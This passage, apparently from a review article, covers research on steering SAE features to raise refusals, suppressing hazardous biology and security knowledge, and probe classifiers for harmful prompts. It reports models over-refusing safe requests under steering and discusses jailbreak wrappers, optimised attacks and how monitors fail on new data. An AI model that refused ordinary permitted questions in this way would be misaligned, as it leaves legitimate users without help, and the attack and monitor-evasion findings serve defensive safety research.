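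The drop in MMLU and GSM8K scores is harder to explain than the false refusals. The steered model gave more wrong answers, but O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused a benchmark question. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. The losses weren't concentrated in sensitive subjects. Accuracy fell from 81% to 27% in high-school world history and from 50% to 36% in virology.

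Steering caused most of the benchmark losses. When the team passed the activations through the SAE without steering, MMLU fell by only about two points and GSM8K rose slightly. The team also amplified feature 216, which makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy, and the losses were sometimes larger than with the refusal feature. In one answer, the model said that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Strongly amplifying a single feature seems to damage the model's other abilities, whatever the feature represents.

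Gentler steering did much less damage. Clamping features 22373 and 20528 both to 4 cut the success rate of attacks that append optimised text to a prompt from 53.8% to 13.0%. MMLU scores fell by three points and GSM8K scores rose by two. But the team prepared these attacks against unsteered models, so an attacker who optimised against a steered model might do better.

Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, showed the same trade-off. Clamping one of its features to 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and refusals of safe ones from 3.1% to 11.9%. Its MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 59.1%, and its GSM8K score from 78.9% to 60.7%. The paper gives two figures for false refusals on XSTest in this setting, 60.65% in the main text and 8.00% in an appendix. The first matches the GSM8K score, so it is probably a copying error.

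### Choosing features from one prompt or from pairs

Later researchers have continued to choose features from a single refusal, though this is thin evidence. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. From one refusal of a request for help with hacking, they kept the features active on at least five tokens and selected the most effective one. They chose the layer with the method Arditi and colleagues had used to find the refusal direction. They then added a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every position except the first. In Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, the share of prompts refused changed as follows.

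| Test | Safe, unsteered | Safe, steered | Unsafe, unsteered | Unsafe, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 3.2% | 51.6% | 68.5% | 95.0% |
| WildGuard | 4.4% | 30.7% | 40.5% | 54.9% |
| Mixed set | 0.8% | 28.5% | 76.0% | 93.0% |

On all three tests, refusals of safe prompts rose by more percentage points than refusals of unsafe ones. This is consistent with the stated aim of He et al., which was to make the model refuse whether or not the request was harmful. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed less. It refused 76.0% of unsafe XSTest prompts, up from 59.5%, and 9.6% of safe ones, up from 4.4%.

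The experiment shows that the feature affects refusal, but it is weak evidence that steering with it would work as a safeguard. The team counted any response containing a stock phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal, and they did not test the model's ordinary abilities under steering. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell almost to zero when they steered with a random feature or too strongly with the chosen one. They attribute both results to steering disrupting the model. Counting phrases can't show whether a disrupted model is giving harmful answers or writing nonsense.

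An alternative is to choose features by comparing prompts. He and colleagues cite a 2025 workshop paper by Bhargav and Zhu that used contrasting prompts to choose features for controlling refusal rates. Assogba and colleagues developed a more specific comparison in a method called CC-Delta. They paired each harmful request with a version in which the same words sat inside a wrapper, a text meant to get the model to comply. Because the request appeared word for word in both versions, they could compare feature activity on the same tokens:

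d = mean(z on the request alone) − mean(z on the same words inside the wrapper)

For each feature, a statistical test checked whether this difference was consistently above or below zero across the pairs. The team ranked the features that passed by the size of the typical difference relative to its spread. They then steered the top-ranked features by their average differences, multiplied by a strength α. If a feature's activity averages 4 on plain requests and 1 on wrapped ones, CC-Delta adds 3 to it when α = 1. The method restores some features that the wrapper had weakened and reduces others that it had strengthened.

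The team used 2,020 pairs built from five kinds of wrapper and tested CC-Delta on four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They mainly compared it with contrastive activation addition, which also steers by a difference between averages but works on raw activations instead of SAE features. CC-Delta gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness in all four models, including against kinds of attack the team hadn't used to choose features. It preserved MMLU scores, instruction following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. A method that fine-tunes the model reached higher peak safety in three of the four models, but it used about twice as much training data and can't be adjusted while the model runs.

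Using CC-Delta, which steers on every input, Assogba and colleagues were able to increase safety greatly with almost no change in MMLU scores. Steering on every input therefore does not necessarily destroy a model's factual knowledge. The Phi-3 Mini experiments clamped one feature to a high value at an early layer, while CC-Delta shifted a selected set of features, often tens or hundreds of them, at middle layers by amounts learned from data. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

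However, instruction following declined roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. The researchers suspect that resisting these attacks and following instructions are closely linked, which makes sense, since a wrapper works by giving the model instructions. None of their three measures of usefulness counts refusals of harmless requests, so it is hard to tell from these results how often the steered model would refuse a microbiologist's harmless questions.

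### Steering only when a condition holds

A safe request needs no push towards refusal, so an obvious remedy is to leave it alone. Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, after finding that steering along a refusal direction can reduce a model's general performance. Their method uses two directions. A condition direction c determines whether to intervene, and a refusal direction r produces the refusal. In simplified form, with h' as the altered activation and α as the strength of the steering:

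h' = h + α·r, if cos(h, c) > θ

h' = h, otherwise

The threshold θ determines how closely the activation must match the condition. If c is the toy weapons direction from the background section, (0, 1), and θ is 0.7, the historian's activation (3, 2) has a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with c, so the model answers as usual. A request with the activation (1, 3) has a similarity of about 0.95, so the model refuses.

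This separates deciding when to refuse from producing the refusal, so a developer can improve one without changing the other. The method must still distinguish harmful requests from other questions about weapons. If the condition were a weapons direction, a historian's question that focused on weapons would also cross the threshold. A harmfulness direction like the one Zhao and colleagues found would be a more promising condition, if it worked on technical questions.

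O'Brien and colleagues tested conditional steering on Phi-3 Mini, using a separate classifier instead of the condition direction. WildGuard's creators had trained the classifier, a version of the open 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B, to recognise unsafe prompts. When the classifier flagged a prompt, the system clamped feature 22373 to 12. Otherwise, it bypassed the SAE. The model refused 85.9% of unsafe WildGuard prompts, compared with 96.0% under constant steering and 58.3% without steering. It refused 9.1% of safe prompts, compared with 68.4% under constant steering. The model scored 66.2% on MMLU, compared with 68.8% without steering, and 84.7% on GSM8K, slightly above its unsteered score.

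Most of the benchmark loss in the Phi-3 Mini study therefore came from steering inputs that didn't need it. Steering was no less damaging on flagged prompts, which matters little when the model should refuse but a great deal when the classifier flags a harmless prompt by mistake. The remaining 2.6-point loss on MMLU suggests that the classifier mistakenly flagged roughly 8% of the questions, assuming flagged questions lost as much accuracy on average as all questions did under constant steering.

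These figures may also overstate the classifier's performance, because it came from the same project as the test prompts. It is unclear what steering adds once a system has a good classifier. The developer could return a fixed refusal to every prompt the classifier flags, which would refuse all of them without an SAE. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering when the classifier is uncertain and an automatic refusal would be too blunt. That seems the most sensible use, but they didn't test it.

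Another of their experiments shows why the gate has to be accurate. They multiplied feature 22373's natural activity instead of clamping it to a fixed value, so the feature stayed off wherever it had been off. Multiplying by 100 left MMLU almost unchanged at 67.7%, but raised false refusals on XSTest from 21.6% to 32.8% without increasing refusals of unsafe prompts. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU to 1.8%, far below random guessing. The refusal feature must be weakly active on ordinary exam questions, so its own activity is a poor signal of when to steer.

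### Suppressing hazardous knowledge

Refusal steering leaves the model's knowledge in place, whereas unlearning aims at the knowledge itself. The standard of comparison is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the retraining method from the background section, which came from the same paper as the WMDP benchmark. Its loss has two terms:

L = mean ‖h_new − c·u‖² on the forget texts + α · mean ‖h_new − h_old‖² on the retain texts

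Here h_old and h_new are the activations before and after retraining, u is a random direction that stays fixed during training, c sets its length, and α sets the weight of the retain texts. Once the activations on hazardous texts are close to c·u, they carry little information that the later layers can use.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, asked whether clamping SAE features could do the same job in a way that people can inspect. They used the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP and two small Google models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested each model only on questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it.

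Even this strict filter didn't guarantee that the model knew the biology. When shown only the options, gemma-2b-it still answered 39 of the 172 questions correctly in every order. Some options can be guessed from their wording, such as "All of the above", and the longest option is correct in 42% of all the biology questions. When a method lowers a WMDP score, part of the drop may therefore come from lost test-taking skill.

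Farrell and colleagues first examined a single feature, number 9163 at layer 9 of gemma-2b-it. They chose it as a representative biology feature, not a weapons feature. It is active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its activity reached 10.88 on the WMDP biology text and 2.6 on a sample of ordinary web text. They tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in animals, whose correct answer was A.

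The intervention set the feature to a fixed value only on tokens where it was active. Setting it to 0, which removes its contribution, still left the model giving A a probability above 0.99, and little changed down to −5. Between −10 and −15, the probability of A began to fall and that of C rose. By about −20, the model gave C a probability above 0.99. The answer stayed the same down to −200, but the damage to the model's predictions on ordinary web text grew by several orders of magnitude over that range, from a very low starting point. Scores on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at clamp values down to −30.

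The failure of clamping to 0 suggests that the model could still get the answer from other parts of the activation. Clamping to a large negative value removes the feature but can also push the activation far outside its normal range. In the toy example, clamping the weapons feature from 1 to −20 subtracts 21 units of its direction and moves the activation from (3, 2) to (3, −19). Clamping this far may confuse the model without removing any particular piece of knowledge.

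To test whether the specific directions mattered, the researchers kept the biology features as triggers but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features instead. In gemma-2-2b-it, this made unlearning much weaker and increased the damage to ordinary text, so the directions did matter. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked just as well. The biology features in that model seem to have served mainly as a detector, and almost any large push was enough to spoil the answer.

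RMU may work in a similar way to negative clamping. According to Farrell and colleagues, Arditi and Chughtai recovered a significant part of an RMU model's lost knowledge by editing its activations, and suggested that RMU partly teaches the model to detect hazardous prompts and then add a large vector that swamps everything else. If so, neither method fully erases the knowledge. This is certain for clamping, because it never changes the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp, so clamping makes sense only for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

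Clamping one feature affects only some questions, so Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in gemma-2-2b-it. They discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of tokens in Wikipedia text, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the WMDP forget texts. Clamping could lower the WMDP score about as much as RMU did, but it hurt performance more on unrelated multiple-choice questions and less on predicting ordinary web text. They concluded that either SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve before clamping could match fine-tuning methods such as RMU.

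These clamps acted only where the chosen features were active but still had side effects, which agrees with the multiplication experiment on Phi-3 Mini. Even a conditional intervention can have side effects if its trigger also occurs in ordinary text.

The side-effect tests also don't cover the people most likely to be affected. The researchers used MMLU questions on US history, geography, computer science and human ageing because they wanted to measure damage outside biology. But a feature for natural selection is active on a great deal of harmless biology, and clamping it to −20 could well make the model give a student a wrong answer about evolution when it would otherwise have given a correct one.

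### Two later methods

Khoriaty and colleagues tried to reduce the side effects with a stricter trigger. They used gemma-2-2b, which was not trained for conversation, and an SAE at layer 7. They noticed that most features are rarely exactly zero, so a rule that clamps any feature above zero intervenes too often. Their first variant, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold slightly. Their second, Refusal Clamp, clamps a single separate feature, labeled as related to refusal, when any of ten biology features exceeds the threshold. They also chose their biology features by comparing the WMDP forget texts with harmless biology texts instead of with Wikipedia.

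They combined forgetting and retention into one score. Retention R is the share of a model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing that survives the intervention, with a maximum of 1. The score, which they call Alignment, is then

Alignment = R_MMLU × (1 − R_WMDP)

A method that removed all the WMDP knowledge and kept all the MMLU knowledge would score 1.

| Method | WMDP biology correct | MMLU subjects correct | Alignment |
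|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp has the best Alignment score, but it doesn't clearly beat RMU. It lowered the WMDP score by 4.3 points more than RMU did, but lost 3.6 points on MMLU, where RMU lost none. Which method is better depends on how much a developer values a lower WMDP score against an unchanged MMLU score, and the combined score doesn't show that trade-off. The lead of 0.016 is also small for a comparison between the best settings of each method. The comparison may favour clamping, since its features were chosen with harmless biology, while RMU used Wikipedia text as its retain set. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates their method's score slightly on subjects that touch on biology.

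Conditional clamping has narrowed, and may have closed, the gap that Farrell and colleagues found, but it has not reversed their result. Khoriaty and colleagues used optimised text to attack both the RMU model and the clamped one, but failed to recover the knowledge from either, and both models kept producing gibberish. They take this mainly as a sign that their attack was too weak, because stronger attacks have broken established unlearning methods before.

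*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger challenge to weight editing. Its method, ARIA, uses SAE features only to detect hazardous subjects, without clamping them. As the model writes, ARIA records three things for each feature: the share of tokens on which it has been active, its highest activity so far, and its highest activity in the first 64 tokens. A linear probe combines these into a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, ARIA replaces the answer with "I don't know." Otherwise, it leaves the output unchanged. The researchers use harmless examples to set the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate.

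The design makes the cost easy to reason about. Assume that the fixed reply never reveals anything hazardous. Then

average leakage ≤ (share of hazardous cases missed) × (largest possible leakage)

average loss of ability ≤ (false-positive rate) × (largest possible loss)

If the detector wrongly triggers at 1% of the points within harmless replies, the average loss per point can't exceed 1% of the worst loss. But one false trigger can spoil a whole reply, and a long reply has many points where this can happen.

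The researchers tested ARIA on two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B-it. It lowered accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions to well below the level reached with the weight-editing methods, including RMU, while MMLU scores stayed within 1% of the original model's. Three kinds of attack designed to recover the knowledge changed the amount of forgetting by less than 1%.

ARIA shows that SAE features can support a better trade-off than weight editing, at least on this test. It doesn't overturn the finding about clamping, because it replaces clamping with a detector and a fixed reply, and it was tested on computer-security questions instead of biology. The task was also fairly easy in one respect, since the harmless questions came from MMLU, a broad academic exam. A detector could do well by recognising the subject of computer security, without distinguishing hazardous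 security questions from harmless ones. Accuracy on MMLU is therefore weak evidence of how often ARIA would answer "I don't know" to a network administrator's routine questions about protecting a server.

These bounds and the conditional experiment on Phi-3 Mini suggest that strong steering damages whatever computation it touches, so steering on every input also degrades responses to ordinary requests. A good gate limits steering to flagged inputs, which prevents most of the average loss in ability. The legitimate requests still affected are those that most resemble hazardous ones, and general benchmarks contain few of them. Gentle steering with well-chosen features can also limit the damage, as CC-Delta demonstrates, but it still reduced those models' ability to follow instructions.

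The models in these experiments all have between about 1 and 9 billion parameters. Researchers need access to a model's activations, and SAEs are expensive to train, so they tend to use small open models, often ones for which someone has already released SAEs. Larger models or larger SAEs might have features that separate refusal from other abilities more cleanly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this about larger SAEs, since theirs was relatively small. They also note that Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar trade-off in a study of social bias, where feature steering produced the desired behaviour but could reduce overall performance. This makes it less likely that the trade-off is peculiar to Phi-3 Mini, but developers can't infer from it how large the loss would be in a current commercial model.

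### What the models did instead of answering

Few of these interventions gave the user a safer answer that was still useful, though researchers sometimes describe them as redirecting the model. The Phi-3 Mini and Qwen3 experiments were designed to produce refusals. Clamping feature 9163 made gemma-2b-it choose a wrong answer with high confidence. Refusal Clamp sets the refusal feature to −500, and under attack the model produced gibberish instead of refusals. ARIA gives the same three-word reply to everything it flags. In RMU, "misdirection" means that training pushes the activations in a random direction. After RMU, gemma-2b-it answered A to 62% of the WMDP questions, compared with 25% before.

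For someone with a legitimate question, a confident wrong answer is worse than a refusal or an "I don't know." A student who gets either of those at least knows to look elsewhere. A confident wrong answer could mislead her, and in a hospital laboratory it could be dangerous.

Amplifying the philosophy feature came closest to making the model change the subject. When O'Brien and colleagues did this in Phi-3 Mini and asked how to sabotage a neighbour's brakes, the model discussed sabotage as a critique of reason. But it also answered a question about cancelling a mobile subscription by discussing Immanuel Kant.

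A useful redirection would look more like the behaviour associated with the refuse-and-redirect feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model detects harm and offers an alternative. The usual scoring would not distinguish this from a full refusal. On XSTest, O'Brien and colleagues counted a response as a full refusal if it offered only alternatives to what the user asked for, and they counted partial refusals as full ones too. A model that withheld a hazardous detail but explained the safe part of the subject would score the same as one that declined to say anything.

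## Classifiers trained on labelled harmful and harmless requests

Conditional steering and ARIA both depend on a detector that flags prompts that need attention. This detector is usually a probe trained on prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. Such classifiers often score almost perfectly on new prompts from the same collections as the training prompts. They tend to do much worse on prompts from elsewhere, often because they have learned characteristics of the collections rather than of harm.

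### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether SAE features help a classifier tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They called the results preliminary. They were interested in classifiers because a classifier might make different mistakes from a model's safety training, so a developer could catch more harmful prompts by using both.

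One study compared linear probes trained on raw activations from a model's middle layer with linear probes trained on the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features computed from those activations. The feature-based classifier was trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of features for a person to inspect. The study tested a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had 1 million features.

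The training prompts were synthetic rather than collected from people. The team tested the classifiers on several synthetic sets and one "human" set. The first synthetic set resembled the training data. The third contained the second set's prompts, translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in encodings such as base64, which turns text into letters, digits and symbols.

A prompt has many tokens, but a linear probe needs a single list of numbers. For a prompt with n tokens, where z_{i,j} is the activity of feature j on token i, the team tried two ways to get one:

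last token: z_j = z_{n,j}

max pooling: z_j = the largest of z_{1,j}, …, z_{n,j}

In the toy dictionary from the background section, the historian's question produced activities of (2, 1, 0) at its last token. Suppose the activities were (4, 3, 0) on the word "anthrax" and no higher on any other token. The last-token classifier receives (2, 1, 0) and the max-pooled one receives (4, 3, 0). Max pooling can therefore detect a subject that the user mentioned only once, early in a long prompt, but it also allows a single word to raise the score of the whole prompt.

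With max pooling, the classifier had roughly 100 times as many active features per prompt. Feature classifiers then did about as well as or slightly better than raw-activation classifiers on the synthetic sets. But on the human set, the last token worked better than max pooling, and in Claude 3 Sonnet raw activations did slightly better than features. Bricken and colleagues aren't sure why, but suspect that max pooling makes the classifier overfit to the synthetic prompts. The results on the human set are more worrying, since a deployed classifier has to handle prompts written by people.

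Templeton and colleagues found that a concept is more likely to have its own feature if it appears often in the SAE's training text, so Bricken and colleagues added extra biology text to theirs. This improved the classifier on every test set except the human one. Performance also depended on whether the training texts for the model, the SAE and the classifier were consistent in including or omitting the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's.

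The feature classifier had its clearest advantage over the raw-activation classifier on the translated and encoded prompts. With a dictionary trained on a mix that was 90% biology, it reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The raw-activation classifier classified a question about the long-term complications of pneumonia differently in standard spelling and in texting shorthand, while the feature classifier correctly classified both versions as harmless.

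Another experiment makes it doubtful that the SAE had isolated the information that matters. The team trained a classifier on the residual alone, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it did about as well as the classifiers trained on features or on raw activations. This is possibly because the sparsity penalty makes every feature slightly too weak, which leaves some of each feature in the residual. The team did not investigate further.

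### A readable rule and a spurious cue

Features are easier to read than raw activations. One way the team used this was to train decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions. A simplified tree checked only whether each of three features was active. These features responded to mentions of dangerous pathogens, questions about airborne dispersal and questions about keeping a pathogen viable. A biologist could read this rule and object to it, for instance because hospital infection control staff might ask about all three subjects. However, the trees were less accurate than the linear probes.

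Second, the team looked at the features with the largest weights in the linear probe. One was active on instructions to format the answer like an academic publication, and it had a large negative weight, so the probe counted it as evidence of harmlessness. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in the first three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. The classifier had correctly learned a pattern in its training data, but one unrelated to whether a request is hazardous. Relying on such a pattern makes a classifier unreliable, because a harmful request can include the same formatting instructions.

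The raw-activation classifier had learned the same cue, but nobody could have seen this by reading its weights. When the team removed the formatting feature and retrained the feature classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the human one. The cue had evidently contributed to some of the high scores on the synthetic sets.

Generated training data is hard to avoid when real examples are scarce, as they are for weapons. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, measured how much it helps. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to expand sets of one to ten real spam emails. A modest number of generated emails helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the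 generated text. Adding harmless examples was safer. With ten or fewer real spam emails, probes trained with 1,750 legitimate emails usually beat those trained with equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails. The risk of learning a generator's style surely applies to weapons too, but these numbers may not, because spam is a much simpler concept than a hazardous biology question.

### Are features better than raw activations?

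Most later studies have favoured raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, using its raw activations or up to 128 SAE features from the last token.

Their test imitates a developer who, for each task, picks whichever of several methods does best on validation data and then measures it on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the choices made the test results slightly worse on average, even though an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. SAE probes also didn't help when training data was scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong, although the team had expected features to be most useful in these conditions.

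Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why Bricken and colleagues had found an advantage. They point out that max pooling suits features, which stand for recognisable concepts, but makes little sense for raw activations, where each number mixes many concepts. A fair comparison needs some other way to combine raw activations across tokens. They used an attention probe:

score = Σ_i a_i (h_i · v), where a_i = exp(h_i · q) / Σ_k exp(h_k · q)

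The learned vector v scores each token, and the learned vector q determines the token's weight a_i. The weights are positive and add up to 1. On 60 of the tasks, max-pooled SAE probes beat probes that read only the last token's raw activation 19.6% of the time. When the comparison also included the attention probe, the SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time, so much of the apparent benefit of features had come from reading the whole prompt rather than only the last token.

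The bioweapons result may still hold, because the 113 tasks used general-purpose SAEs, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on extra biology text. Their data isn't available, so others can't repeat the comparison. Given the results on the 113 tasks, though, a developer should try an attention probe before training a specialised SAE.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the study closest to the subject of weapons. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on different datasets with unfamiliar kinds of added text. Linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. Those with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on conversations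 closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction was also significantly worse on the unfamiliar data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about intent.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, got results more favourable to features. Working at OpenAI, they used a version of GPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for violence, harassment and other restricted content. Max-pooled features detected violence and harassment better than the last token's raw activation did. Max pooling or averaging the raw activations didn't help, but Tillman and Mossing didn't test an attention probe, so their comparison may have the weakness that Kantamneni and colleagues identified.

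These studies disagree most about translated prompts. Bricken and colleagues found that features held up better than raw activations on them. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and found that feature probes did worse on other languages than raw-activation probes with similar English scores. Kantamneni and colleagues show how this can happen. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the text into French, because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase. Feature probes will therefore handle translated prompts better if their features respond to a concept in many languages rather than only to English words. The extra biology text may have given Bricken and colleagues more of these multilingual features, but nobody has checked.

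Raw activations seem the better default for a weapons classifier, and Bricken and colleagues themselves call them a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters most. Features are still useful for inspecting training data. Smith and colleagues used them to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether the text ended in a bracket, and removed the differences before comparing probes. An ordinary probe can also reveal such cues. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed through a feature that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then found the same cue by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it scored highest.

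### Removing the harm and keeping the structure

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed prompts to test how much classifiers depend on cues in general, rather than on one particular cue. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation, in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to separate a dataset of malicious prompts from a dataset of harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets.

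A much simpler classifier, which counted words and short phrases without using a language model, did almost as well, with accuracy above 95% for most pairs of datasets. This shows that the datasets are easy to tell apart by wording, but it doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording, since a probe that had learned to recognise harm would also score well.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became a question about making bread. For Gemma 3 4B, a classifier trained on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and Dolly, a set of harmless ones, correctly identified all the original malicious prompts. But it also flagged 72.5% of the cleaned prompts as harmful because they resembled harmful ones.

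The team then had GPT-4o rephrase the cleaned prompts to keep their harmless meaning but remove the original sentence patterns. The table gives accuracy for classifiers trained on harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca.

| Model | Original harmful prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
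| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Sentence patterns evidently had a large effect on the verdict. Vocabulary did too, since the classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain words such as "kill". Such errors are especially serious in conversations about CBRN subjects, where harmless and hazardous questions share many terms.

The classifiers also missed harmful prompts. The team trained one for Gemma 3 27B on Alpaca and a set of forbidden questions, and it was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from those sources. On two other collections of harmful requests, it caught none of the prompts in HarmBench and 1.2% of those in AdvBench.

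Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent to probing, because logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the cleaned prompts. This goes further than the evidence, because all three kinds of classifier learned from the same pairs of datasets, in which sentence patterns and vocabulary were enough to get nearly every answer right. Nothing in the training data penalised a classifier for using them. The obvious remedy would be to add cleaned prompts to the training set as harmless examples, but the team didn't report testing this. There is some reason to expect it to help, because Kale and Vishwanath's closely matched examples greatly reduced false alarms in prompt-injection probes.

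Smith and colleagues' nearly perfect probes also suggest that training data is a large part of the problem. Their training set included prompts that contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocuous, such as the number of words in it, so harmful vocabulary alone was not enough to identify a harmful prompt. They also removed the formatting differences they found. The two studies used different test data, so training data may not explain all of the difference between their results, but it very likely explains some of it.

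Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. The researchers infer that the models understand harm and that the probes do not capture this understanding. But the test covered only the original datasets, in which a simple classifier based on word counts could mostly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been a better test of understanding.

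### Holding out a whole dataset

A developer can test a classifier on a dataset that played no part in its training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful ones included direct requests, attempts to get around a model's refusals and prompt injections. Fomin trained a linear probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

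For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Three other models also scored above 0.99 on familiar datasets, but fell to 0.920, 0.845 and 0.829 on new ones. These figures are averages, and individual results varied widely. One set of prompt injections was almost entirely detectable with Llama 3.1 8B but completely undetectable with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model.

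Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognises the dataset also knows the label. Recognising the dataset turned out to be easy: a classifier trained for that purpose named the right one 96.6% of the time from SAE features. To find out which features served mainly as dataset markers, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, w_j, with its weight when dataset i was missing from the training data, w_j^(−i):

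r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i

If a feature's weight is 0.8 when the classifier is trained on every dataset and 0.04 when one is left out, r_j is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, and the feature was useful mainly because of that dataset. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 3 27B had an r_j below 0.5 and were counted as markers of a single dataset.

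Removing these features made almost no difference. Setting the 14 suspect features in Llama to zero changed the AUROC by 0.1 points on a scale of 100, because other features carried similar information. Fomin also tried seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training datasets, and none came close to closing the gap. Finding a feature such as the academic-formatting cue can show a developer that the data has a problem, but deleting the feature may not solve it, and changing the data seems more promising.

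Raw activations again did better than features in Llama, with an AUROC of 0.912 against 0.838 on new datasets. In Gemma 3 27B, the feature probe did better, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3% for the raw probe. An earlier study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), trained both kinds of probe on a different task, telling whether a question can be answered, and also found that their performance varied widely on new datasets.

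Llama Guard, Meta's text classifier, detected direct harmful requests better than the Llama probe did. This category includes most plainly worded weapons requests. On unseen datasets, the probe caught 69.7% of direct harmful requests and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard caught 97.4% and flagged 3.0%. Meta trained Llama Guard for this kind of request, which may have given it an advantage. The probe did much better than Llama Guard on prompt injections and disguised requests, so it could be reasonable to use both.

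### Asking the model to classify before reading the probe

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to improve results on unseen datasets by changing the model's input before applying the probe. The idea comes from Tillman and Mossing, who copied each passage into a new prompt that asked whether it contained, for example, violence, and trained a probe on the activation at the end of that prompt. This method needed less training data than their others and generally worked better on unfamiliar passages, but the model had to process every passage a second time.

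David and Fomin avoid most of that overhead. After the model has processed the user's prompt, the system adds an instruction of about 29 tokens that tells the model to begin its reply by classifying the input. The probe reads the activation at the end of the instruction. The system then removes the instruction before answering the user, so it doesn't affect the answer.

They compared several versions of the instruction to find out which part of it matters. One asked the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and another asked it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B. A third only told the model to read carefully, and a fourth stated an irrelevant fact about the ocean. They used 13 datasets, nine of which contained harmful prompts, and tested each probe only on datasets left out of its training. The table gives averages over those nine.

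| Model | Added instruction | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.90 | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A or B | 0.93 | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Malicious or benign | 0.94 | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | None | 0.94 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | A or B | 0.95 | 34.4% |
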